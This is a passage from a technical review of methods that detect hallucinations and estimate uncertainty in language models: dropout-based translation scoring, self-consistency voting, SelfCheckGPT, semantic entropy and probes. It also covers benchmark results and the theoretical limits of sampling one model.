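One Estonian sentence in the data is about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika. The model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". With dropout on, one version had "bullet" instead of "thread", and another read "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin". When the model translated a sentence well, the versions differed only in small ways, such as "gap" for "split".

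Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. The table shows each score's correlation with their ratings, with signs adjusted so that higher is better. The last row shows a system trained on human ratings.

| Score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no dropout | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
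| Mean probability over masks | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Variance of probability over masks | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Trained quality predictor | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Comparing the wording worked best for Sinhala and Nepali, the languages with the least training data. It nearly matched the mean probability on three other pairs and was clearly worse on English–German, where almost all the translations were good, so there was little to detect. The variance of the probabilities is the closest of these scores to ensemble disagreement but did worst in every column. Fomicheva and colleagues explain that it does not account for how probable the translation was. They also note that a sentence with several good translations will produce varied wording,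 so similarity of wording reflects ambiguity in the source as well as gaps in the model's knowledge.

This method is halfway between an ensemble and sampling. As in an ensemble, the effective weights change from pass to pass, and Fomicheva and colleagues note that test-time dropout can count as an ensemble. But all the masked networks come from one training run, so they share any errors from that run. The wording score also compares finished texts, as later sampling methods would. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can apply the masks.

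In a smaller test on 400 Estonian sentences, Fomicheva and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble of four separately trained models. They scored each translation by its probability rather than its wording. The correlation with human ratings was 0.538 for the ensemble, 0.526 for dropout and 0.482 for an ordinary single model. The probability of one randomly sampled translation did about as well, at 0.533, but the sampled translations were much worse, with an average rating of 42 instead of 59. With 400 sentences, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so the top three are too close to rank. The results do suggest that one network with dropout can predict translation quality about as well as four networks.

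Comparing wording did less well than reverse mutual information in a test by Malinin and Gales. They borrowed the idea of comparing wording from Fomicheva and colleagues and other work on dropout, and applied it to translations from their separately trained English–German models. Its AUROC was 0.81 on English with shuffled words, compared with 0.97 for reverse mutual information, and 0.47 on French, compared with 0.80. If several models copy a French sentence to the output, their texts match, although their probabilities may still differ.

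### Voting among one model's solutions

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, left both the weights and the network unchanged. Only the random draw varied, and they compared final answers. Their aim was to make language models more accurate at reasoning, and detecting errors was a by-product. Self-consistency has four steps:

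1. Give the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Draw m solutions to the new question at random. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones.

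On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and a version of GPT-3's from 60.1% to 78.0%. The accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

In mathematical terms, the vote looks for the answer a with the highest total probability

P(a) = Σ P(r, a)

where the sum runs over every line of reasoning r that could lead to it. No one can list them all, but the share of samples that end in a estimates the sum under the chosen sampling settings. With 40 samples, the standard error of that share is at most 0.08. Comparing answers is therefore an indirect way to measure a probability that the model never states.

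The probability of a single solution was much less useful. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by its solution's probability, adjusted for length, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes. The model gave similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong.

They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence, so that a model can to some extent "know when it doesn't know". Their evidence was a plot of accuracy against agreement, which shows a trend across many questions but doesn't establish how well agreement separates individual right answers from wrong ones.

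Wang and colleagues compare self-consistency to an ensemble explicitly. They write that it acts "more like a 'self-ensemble'" built on a single language model. Their main comparison with ensembles also used a single model, Google's LaMDA, and varied its prompt:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | MultiArith accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 17.1% | 51.8% |
| Vote over three sets of examples | 18.6% | 57.1% |
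| Vote over 40 orderings of the examples | 19.2% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency, 40 samples | 27.7% | 75.7% |

They report that ensembles of several language models also did much worse than self-consistency. These comparisons all measure accuracy, so they don't show whether disagreement among one model's outputs predicts errors better than disagreement between models.

The term "self-ensemble" also obscures the fact that adding samples from one model only gives a more precise estimate of that model's answer distribution, while adding independent networks to an ensemble can correct individual members' errors. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of draws and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over 40 samples will almost always be right. But if it gives one particular wrong answer on 70% of draws, the vote will almost always be wrong, and adding samples will make a wrong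 result more likely. The disagreement term in the entropy split is always 0 for a single model, because the average prediction is that model's own prediction.

### Why researchers turned to sampling

Training cost is the best-documented reason. Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024) state in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* that large language models need too much compute and memory for ensembles to be practical. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise describe training even one additional model as a significant cost. PaLM has 540 billion weights, so an ensemble of five would have 2.7 trillion and require four more training runs. Drawing forty samples also takes more compute than generating one answer, but anyone who can run the model can do it. Wang and colleagues list needing no extra training among the main advantages of their method.

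Arteaga and colleagues nevertheless consider sampling a poor substitute for an ensemble. They argue that sampling depends on the distribution of a single model's outputs, which may not capture the true uncertainty. They developed a more efficient way to train ensembles instead.

A user who receives only text from a company's interface cannot apply dropout masks or compare probabilities, but can still ask the same question repeatedly. This restriction probably mattered more for later methods than for self-consistency. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 through a public interface, but they could obtain the probabilities of its outputs, since they also tested a method that ranks samples by probability. Another of their models, UL2, was fully open. They chose voting over ranking because it worked better. Hamidieh and colleagues, however, designed their method to use only generated text so that it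 would work on closed models.

Open-ended answers made probabilities harder to use. Malinin and Gales estimated their sums from a few likely outputs, while Fomicheva and colleagues could avoid such sums by measuring how similar the texts were. Self-consistency avoids the problem by requiring a fixed set of possible answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, which a program can match exactly. Wang and colleagues suggested extending it to open text by measuring whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Later sampling methods, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, use such measures.

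### Which links are documented

The four main papers did not build on one another in a single line. Fomicheva and colleagues published before Xiao and Wang, for example, but Xiao and Wang do not cite them. The citations show which earlier work on uncertainty each paper drew on:

| Paper | What varied | What was compared | Earlier uncertainty work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malinin and Gales | Weights | Mainly probabilities | Deep ensembles, test-time dropout, Fomicheva and colleagues |
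| Xiao and Wang | Weights | Probabilities | Deep ensembles, test-time dropout |
| Fomicheva and colleagues | Dropout mask | Probabilities and texts | Deep ensembles, test-time dropout |
| Wang and colleagues | Random draw | Final answers | Neither, in the main text |

The steps from ensembles to dropout and then to comparing texts are well documented. *ChrEnTranslate* (2021), a paper on a Cherokee–English translation system, states that Gal and Ghahramani's work inspired the dropout scores of Fomicheva and colleagues. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) reused several of those scores, including wording similarity, to predict translation quality.

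Self-consistency resembles an ensemble of models, but the evidence does not show that the idea came from one. Wang and colleagues present it as an improvement on greedy decoding and discuss earlier work on reasoning, sampling and ranking outputs. The ensemble methods they cite and test vary the prompt. They also compare self-consistency with an ensemble of trained models, but only to explain how the two differ.

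The connection is more direct in later work on hallucination. Yarin Gal, who proposed test-time dropout with Ghahramani, also co-wrote the semantic entropy paper with Farquhar and colleagues. Hamidieh and colleagues cite deep ensembles and test-time dropout as the basis of their work, and the baseline they aim to improve on is agreement among one model's samples.

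## The case for sampling one model

How consistently a model answers a repeated question tends to depend on whether it learned the answer in training. If the training text stated a fact often enough, the model assigns most of its probability to outputs that give that fact, though their wording may differ. If not, the model usually still produces a fluent answer, but the details come from a wide range of candidates and change between attempts. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) illustrates this with the capital of France. Asked three times, a model that has learned the answer returns Paris each time, while one that hasn't might return Naples, Rome and Berlin.

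One proposed explanation is that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If so, the share of samples that give a particular answer, in any wording, estimates the chance that the answer is right. With ten samples, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.16. Ranking answers by how likely they are to be right doesn't require full calibration. Even if post-training has made a model overconfident, low agreement among its samples is still a useful warning if the answers it repeats more often are right more often.

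Sampling one model cannot measure the disagreement term of the entropy split, but an error detector may not need it. If a question has one right answer and ten samples divide 7, 2 and 1 among three answers, at least three samples are wrong, whatever made them differ. Malinin and Gales used ensembles, so they could measure both terms, and total uncertainty still detected errors better than the disagreement term in every test.

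The check is also easy to add to a system already in use, because it needs no second model that knows the subject, no reference text and no access to the weights. Kang and colleagues consider this a significant advantage over methods that search the internet or consult another model. Searching adds cost and delay, and Kossen and colleagues point out that it may help less with reasoning. Bouchard and Chauhan, of CVS Health, note that companies often generate far more text than people can review. A score for each answer lets reviewers concentrate on the doubtful ones.

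### Asking a model to judge its own samples

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), a team at Anthropic, asked language models to evaluate their own answers. Their score, P(True), is the probability that a model gives to "true" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. It worked better when the model first saw several of its own samples:

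1. Draw five answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Write a new prompt with the question, the five answers as brainstormed ideas, and one of them as the proposed answer.
3. Ask whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false.
4. Record the probability that the model gives to A.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the samples are Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Canberra, and the proposed answer is Sydney. Showing the model the samples lets it compare Sydney with an alternative that came up three times, rather than judge one plausible city on its own. No formula makes the model follow the majority, so it can in principle reject a popular answer.

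Kadavath and colleagues tested self-evaluation on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that self-evaluation improved when the prompt included the model's own samples.

Later studies often use a version with worked examples in the prompt. As Kossen and colleagues describe it, each example contains a question, an answer drawn at low temperature, several samples drawn at high temperature, and a label for whether the answer was correct. The model can learn from these examples that an answer is probably wrong if the samples vary in meaning. This version requires some questions with known answers, and both versions require the model's token probabilities.

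### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

A single score is of limited use for a long text, because a biography may contain eight true sentences and two false ones. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed *SelfCheckGPT* to score each sentence separately, using only generated text. (Gales had earlier worked on ensembles with Malinin.)

The model writes the passage once at temperature 0, then writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the first passage with all 20 samples and averages the results. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison:

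- BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are, using a language model's numerical representations of their words. For each sample, it takes the sentence closest to the one under test.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, then checks whether the original passage and the samples lead to the same answers.
- The n-gram variant fits a simple word-frequency model to the passages and flags sentences that contain words it finds improbable. Its best version counts single words, or unigrams.
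- The NLI variant uses a natural language inference model, trained to judge whether one text entails or contradicts another. The score is the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt variant asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

For example, if 3 samples support a sentence, 15 do not, and the verdict on 2 is unclear, the prompt variant gives it a score of (15 + 2 × 0.5)/20, or 0.8.

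For the test set, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people who have Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators judged 40% of the 1,908 sentences to have major inaccuracies, 33% to have minor ones and 27% to be accurate.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how many of the flagged sentences belong to the target class as the threshold changes. The maximum is 100, and random guessing would score the percentage of sentences that belong to the class. The last column shows the correlation between passages' average scores and their average human ratings.

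| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Unigram | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Variants that directly judge support or contradiction did best, beating GPT-3's own average token probability by a wide margin. So comparing texts can reveal more about errors than the token probabilities of a single text.

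The best variants use a second model, but only to compare texts. In the prompt variant, that model was GPT-3.5, whose own knowledge could have influenced its judgments. The NLI model had much less knowledge and did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the performance comes from comparing the texts. The test covers only one generating model, GPT-3, and one kind of text, and nearly three in four of GPT-3's sentences contained mistakes. Hallucinations would be harder to detect in a current model that makes fewer and subtler errors.

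### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further a year later in *Nature*. The method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Take the answers one at a time and use an NLI model or a language model to compare each with the groups formed so far. If the new answer entails a member of a group and that member entails the new answer, add it to the group. Otherwise, start a new group.
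3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because one answer may be more specific than the other. A model asked where the Eiffel Tower is might say "Paris" or "France". Being in Paris entails being in France, but not the reverse, so a one-way test could group two different answers together.

Let p(s) be the probability that the model produces the text s. The probability of a meaning C is the total probability of every text that expresses it:

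p(C) = Σ p(s), summed over all texts s in C

Semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

where the sum runs over all meanings. In practice, researchers estimate it from samples. The simpler estimate replaces p(C) with the share of samples in the group. It needs no token probabilities and therefore works on closed models.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times, with seven answers meaning Paris, two meaning Lyon and one meaning Marseille. The semantic entropy is

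−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

If all ten answers mean Paris, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0.

Without the grouping step, differences in phrasing would count as uncertainty:

| Ten answers | Entropy of the wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris", worded in ten different ways | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Seven Paris, two Lyon, one Marseille, with one wording for each city | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
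| The same cities, with Paris in three wordings (used 3, 2 and 2 times) and Lyon in two | 2.45 bits | 1.16 bits |
| "1912" five times and "1913" five times | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy of the wording is highest in the first row, where every answer is correct. It is lowest in the last row, where at least half the answers must be wrong if the question asks for a single year. A detector that used this entropy would therefore flag the correct answers first.

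*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) also describes Farquhar and colleagues' other estimate, which uses the probabilities of the sampled texts. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "Lyon" 0.1, the meanings Paris and Lyon get 0.7 and 0.1. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.875 and 0.125, which have an entropy of 0.54 bits. To correct for length, as Malinin and Gales did, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities instead of their product. Ciosek and colleagues describe this step as heuristic.

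Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta, using versions with up to 30 billion weights. Their results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, support the idea that guessing produces scattered answers. Ten sampled answers to a question contained about 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was right and about 3.9 when it was wrong.

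The *Nature* experiments covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The five question sets dealt with trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and math word problems, and the models answered in full sentences. Averaged over all 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with samples and worked examples | 0.698 |
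| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states to predict correctness | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy and entropy without grouping used the same samples, so the difference of 0.10 between them comes mainly from grouping answers by meaning. P(True) and the trained classifier did worse, even though both had the advantage of learning from answers labeled right or wrong.

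Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each text into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered these questions several times, and the entropy of its answers became the claim's score. On biographies of 21 people, this score ranked claims better than a version of P(True) or a simpler self-check. The sample is small, but the result shows that the method can be extended beyond short answers.

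### Why one model, and for which errors

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, not errors that a model has learned to make consistently. They argue that arbitrary errors are a large enough part of the problem to deserve a separate method.

Kuhn and colleagues accepted that an ensemble's disagreement term is useful, but wrote that estimating it for very large models takes special methods and a lot of computation. They also wanted a technique that would work on existing models as released, without retraining or modification. They therefore sampled from a single model, whereas Malinin and Gales had used several.

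These reasons are practical and don't imply that samples carry the same information as separately trained models. Ciosek and colleagues state that they estimate the combined uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues do, and they expect that an accurate model of epistemic uncertainty "would almost certainly lead to improved hallucination detection".

### The cost of sampling

Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Grouping the answers adds to this, since ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions.

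Each additional sample also helps less than the one before. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Five samples will all repeat that answer, leaving the error undetected, about 17% of the time. With ten samples this happens about 3% of the time, and with fifteen about 0.5%. The second five samples expose the error in about 14 more cases out of 100, and the third five in only about two more.

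Consistent with this pattern, Manakul and colleagues found diminishing gains as they increased the number of samples to 20, and the n-gram variant needed the most samples to level off. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 extra answers per question to make their comparisons robust. They did not test smaller numbers, but they note that fewer can be used in practice.

Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify need fewer samples because they estimate entropy more carefully. The simple estimate is 0 after one sample and still 0 after ten identical ones, although ten are much better evidence that the entropy is low. They start with a prior over how the model might divide its probability among meanings, and update it after every sample. For example, if only two meanings are possible and every split between them is equally plausible at first, the expected entropy is 0.72 bits after one sample and 0.36 bits after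 ten identical ones.

The method also uses the probabilities of the generated texts. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct texts seen so far that express it, so even one sample can be informative. If the first sample has a probability of 0.9, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, and with two possible meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.47 bits.

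In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so the method learns from a small separate dataset how many to expect. It keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate is low enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average across datasets, Ciosek and colleagues matched the standard method's AUROC with 41% fewer samples, or about six instead of ten.

Kossen and colleagues remove the need for repeated sampling once a detector is in use. Their semantic entropy probe predicts whether a model's entropy is high or low from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. They build the probe as follows:

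1. For each training question, generate one answer by greedy decoding and save a hidden state.
2. Draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Choose a cutoff between high and low entropy so that the values on each side are as close as possible to that side's mean.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the high or low label from the hidden state.

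After training, the probe needs only one answer and adds almost no computation. It can also use the state at the last token of the question, before the model generates anything. Training requires questions but not their correct answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

Kossen and colleagues tested probes that predict entropy from a model's hidden states, using four question sets and five models, including the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The probes generalized better to new kinds of questions than classifiers trained to predict correctness, but they were less accurate than methods that draw samples for every question. The researchers suggest that entropy is easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is, because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on outside facts. Unlike sampling, probes require access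 to the model's internals.

### Results from recent benchmarks

Bouchard and Chauhan compared scores based on agreement with scores from language model judges. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now old models. On SVAMP, a set of math word problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemini's answers, compared with 0.51 for the best judge. On questions from Google searches, 28% of Gemini's answers were correct, but among answers that scored 0.6 or higher on the best agreement measure, 63% were correct.

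The judges' weak result may be partly due to the scoring. A judge could only label an answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, so many answers tie when ranked. P(True) avoids such ties because it uses the exact probability of "true".

A larger comparison gives less support to sampling. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open-weight models. All the sampling methods used the same five samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for some of the detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were on average, and self-evaluation is P(True) without samples. The last two methods in the table are trained on hidden states.

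| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
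| Probe trained on correctness (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

For all four models, the perplexity of a single answer detected hallucinations better than either sampling method, with a fraction of the computation. Probes did better still, but they were trained on answers to the same kinds of questions, labeled for correctness. Li and colleagues found sampling more competitive on reasoning and code. On math problems, for example, the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.78 for perplexity. For Qwen3 14B, however, it scored only 0.61, compared with 0.78 for perplexity.

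Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the *Nature* study. On math its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.62, although Bouchard and Chauhan had found 0.88 on SVAMP, one of the two math sets. The number of samples may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that the models in OpenHalDet wrote out their reasoning. An entailment model may put two solutions in separate groups if they reach the same number by different steps. If nearly every solution forms its own group, entropy is high for right and wrong answers alike. Self-consistency avoids this by comparing only the final answers.

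The probe results also suggest that semantic entropy was poorly measured. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.810, while semantic entropy itself scored 0.625. A probe may average out some of the noise in five-sample estimates, but Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored higher than the probe when they used ten samples.

Two features of the benchmark call for caution about small differences. The main results include more than a dozen AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.51 but none below 0.50. Scores near chance should fall on both sides of 0.50, so some may have been reversed after the results were known. The labels are also a source of error, because a language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reports that mistakes by automated judges lower the measured scores of better detectors more, which obscures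 the comparison. For example, if half the answers are wrong and the judge mislabels a random 10% of both the right and the wrong answers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.82, while one with 0.60 appears to have 0.58.

Semantic entropy also did badly in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which compared six methods on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Asking the model to rate its own claims had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by agreement among five samples, at 0.638. Semantic entropy as originally defined scored 0.473, slightly worse than guessing, and reached 0.527 only after Cherif reversed its scores. Cherif attributes the worse-than-guessing result to small models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways.

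One of the three datasets was TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, and 93% of the models' answers to them were wrong. This is close to the case that Farquhar and colleagues exclude, so the result confirms their limit more than it refutes their claim. On another dataset, of multiple-choice science questions, only 2.5% of the models' answers were wrong. When such different datasets are combined in one AUROC, any score that happens to be higher on TruthfulQA gets a higher AUROC, even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a dataset.

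Self-evaluation's lead is also uncertain. On questions from Google searches, agreement among samples scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56. Agreement also leads when every combination of model and dataset counts equally, 0.686 to 0.627, but that difference is not statistically significant. *HalluScan* tested small models on only 50 questions per dataset, so it is weak evidence about the systems most people use. None of these three comparisons includes a current frontier model.

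Since no score is best everywhere, some researchers combine several. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average and choose the weights using graded answers. For Gemini, this average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six question sets.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, instead set a limit on false alarms. They first collect prompts that the model answers reliably, then calculate how unusual each of a new prompt's uncertainty scores is compared with the scores for those prompts. If 4 of 99 reliable prompts score at least as high, the resulting value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05. The method flags the prompt if any of these values is low enough, with stricter thresholds when it uses more scores. The performance of individual scores varied widely across four model families and two question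 sets, while the combination did well throughout. But all the scores came from the same 20 samples of one model, so combining them cannot reveal an error that every sample repeats.

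## What the spread of one model's answers measures

The disagreement term of the entropy split is always 0 for a single model, even if other models would contradict it. In the earlier example of a confident conflict, two members of an ensemble put 99% on A and two put 99% on B, which gave 0.92 bits of disagreement. Each member that favors A has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Ten samples from one of them will all be A about 90% of the time, and they don't show that the other half of the ensemble puts 99% on B.

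Hamidieh and colleagues define all variation among one model's answers as aleatoric, so under their definition, resampling that model can never measure epistemic uncertainty.

Even when the disagreement term is 0, the model may still lack the information to answer correctly. Whether that gap shows up as spread among its own answers depends on how good its probabilities are.

### How ignorance can appear in one model's samples

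During pre-training, a model's loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model sees many cases it can't tell apart, and A is right in half of them and B in the other half. If the model gives each answer 50%, its loss is 1 bit per case. If it gives A 99% and B 1%, its loss is 0.01 bits when A is right and 6.64 bits when B is right, an average of 3.33 bits. Training therefore pushes the model toward 50/50, so its samples will vary.

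Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a calibrated model's prediction for an input is the average of the true probabilities over all the inputs the model treats alike. If the model can't distinguish coins biased toward heads from equally common coins with the opposite bias, it gives heads a 50% probability for each of them, just as it would for a fair coin.

Calibration also limits how often two models can confidently contradict each other. A calibrated model is wrong on 1% of the questions where it assigns its answer a 99% probability. When two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so two calibrated models that are each 99% confident on the same 1,000 questions can conflict on at most 20 of them.

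*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a proof. It groups answers by meaning and compares the model's distribution over meanings, p, with the true distribution, p\*. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of p\*, and epistemic uncertainty is the gap KL(p\*‖p), which measures how far p is from p\*. For a single model this gap can be large, even though the disagreement term is always 0. If a question has only one right answer, the gap is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer.

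In this case, high entropy guarantees a large gap. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.88 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 70%. That limit applies to the right answer too, so the gap is at least 0.51 bits.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model's average loss. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 bits per question and, on 80% of questions, assigns one answer a probability of at least 99%. Each time that answer is wrong, the loss is at least 6.64 bits, so these confident errors can occur on at most about 7.5% of all questions. This means at most about 9% of the confident answers are wrong.

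On this account, sampling picks up epistemic uncertainty but mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise classifies variation between sampling runs as "mixed" uncertainty.

### When the probabilities are poor

The argument fails if a model's probabilities don't match how often its answers are right. Even a low average loss limits this mismatch only on average. A model could be right on 91% of its confident answers and wrong on every confident answer about one obscure subject. Sampling at a low temperature also removes some of the spread in the model's original probabilities.

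Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. A model can therefore be well calibrated as a predictor of text and still confidently repeat a common misconception.

Post-training can reduce the spread further. Tomov and colleagues tested semantic entropy on base models and on versions trained to follow instructions, using trivia questions with one right answer. Their score was the chance that, given two questions, semantic entropy ranks the one with the larger gap higher. As with AUROC, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

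The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* concludes that most current methods measure the internal consistency of a model's outputs and cannot detect whether those outputs are correct. This accurately describes the calculation, but consistency can still predict correctness if the model's probabilities are good, and the trivia scores show that it often does.

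### Questions with several right answers

The proof also requires that each question have only one right answer. The table compares two questions from the datasets Tomov and colleagues used. The model answers are invented, and for both questions they split evenly among three options.

| | "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" | "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" |
|---|---|---|
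| True distribution | Heat 35%, fuel 36%, oxygen 29% | Yorkshire 100% |
| Model's answers | Heat, fuel and oxygen, one third each | Yorkshire, Lancashire and Durham, one third each |
| Entropy of the answers | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Gap from the truth | 0.01 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Share of answers that are false | None | Two thirds |

The entropy is the same whether the model's probability is spread over several right answers or over guesses, as with the French city and the obscure birthday. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based on p alone can separate such cases, so drawing more samples wouldn't help. For any p, the true distribution could be identical to p, which makes the gap 0, or the only right answer could be the one with the lowest probability under p. With K possible answers, that lowest probability is at most 1/K, so the gap in the second case is at least log₂ K.

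They extend the argument to ensembles. If three members each put 100% on a different component of the fire triangle, their disagreement is as high as it can be, yet their average is almost exactly right. (Each member is still far from the true distribution, so the disagreement does say something about the members individually.)

Tomov and colleagues needed true answer distributions to test methods on such questions, so they estimated them by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking the name of a princess in *Frozen*, 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna give probabilities of 67% and 33%. They annotated two existing question sets this way and called the results MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions). The table shows the range of scores across three models, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. The ensemble combines the three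 models.

| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Methods that worked well on TriviaQA were often little better than guessing on the other two sets. Their scores fell as the true entropy rose, and many methods ranked the gaps in the wrong order on the most ambiguous questions. On those questions, low entropy in a model's answers often means that the model has missed some of the right answers.

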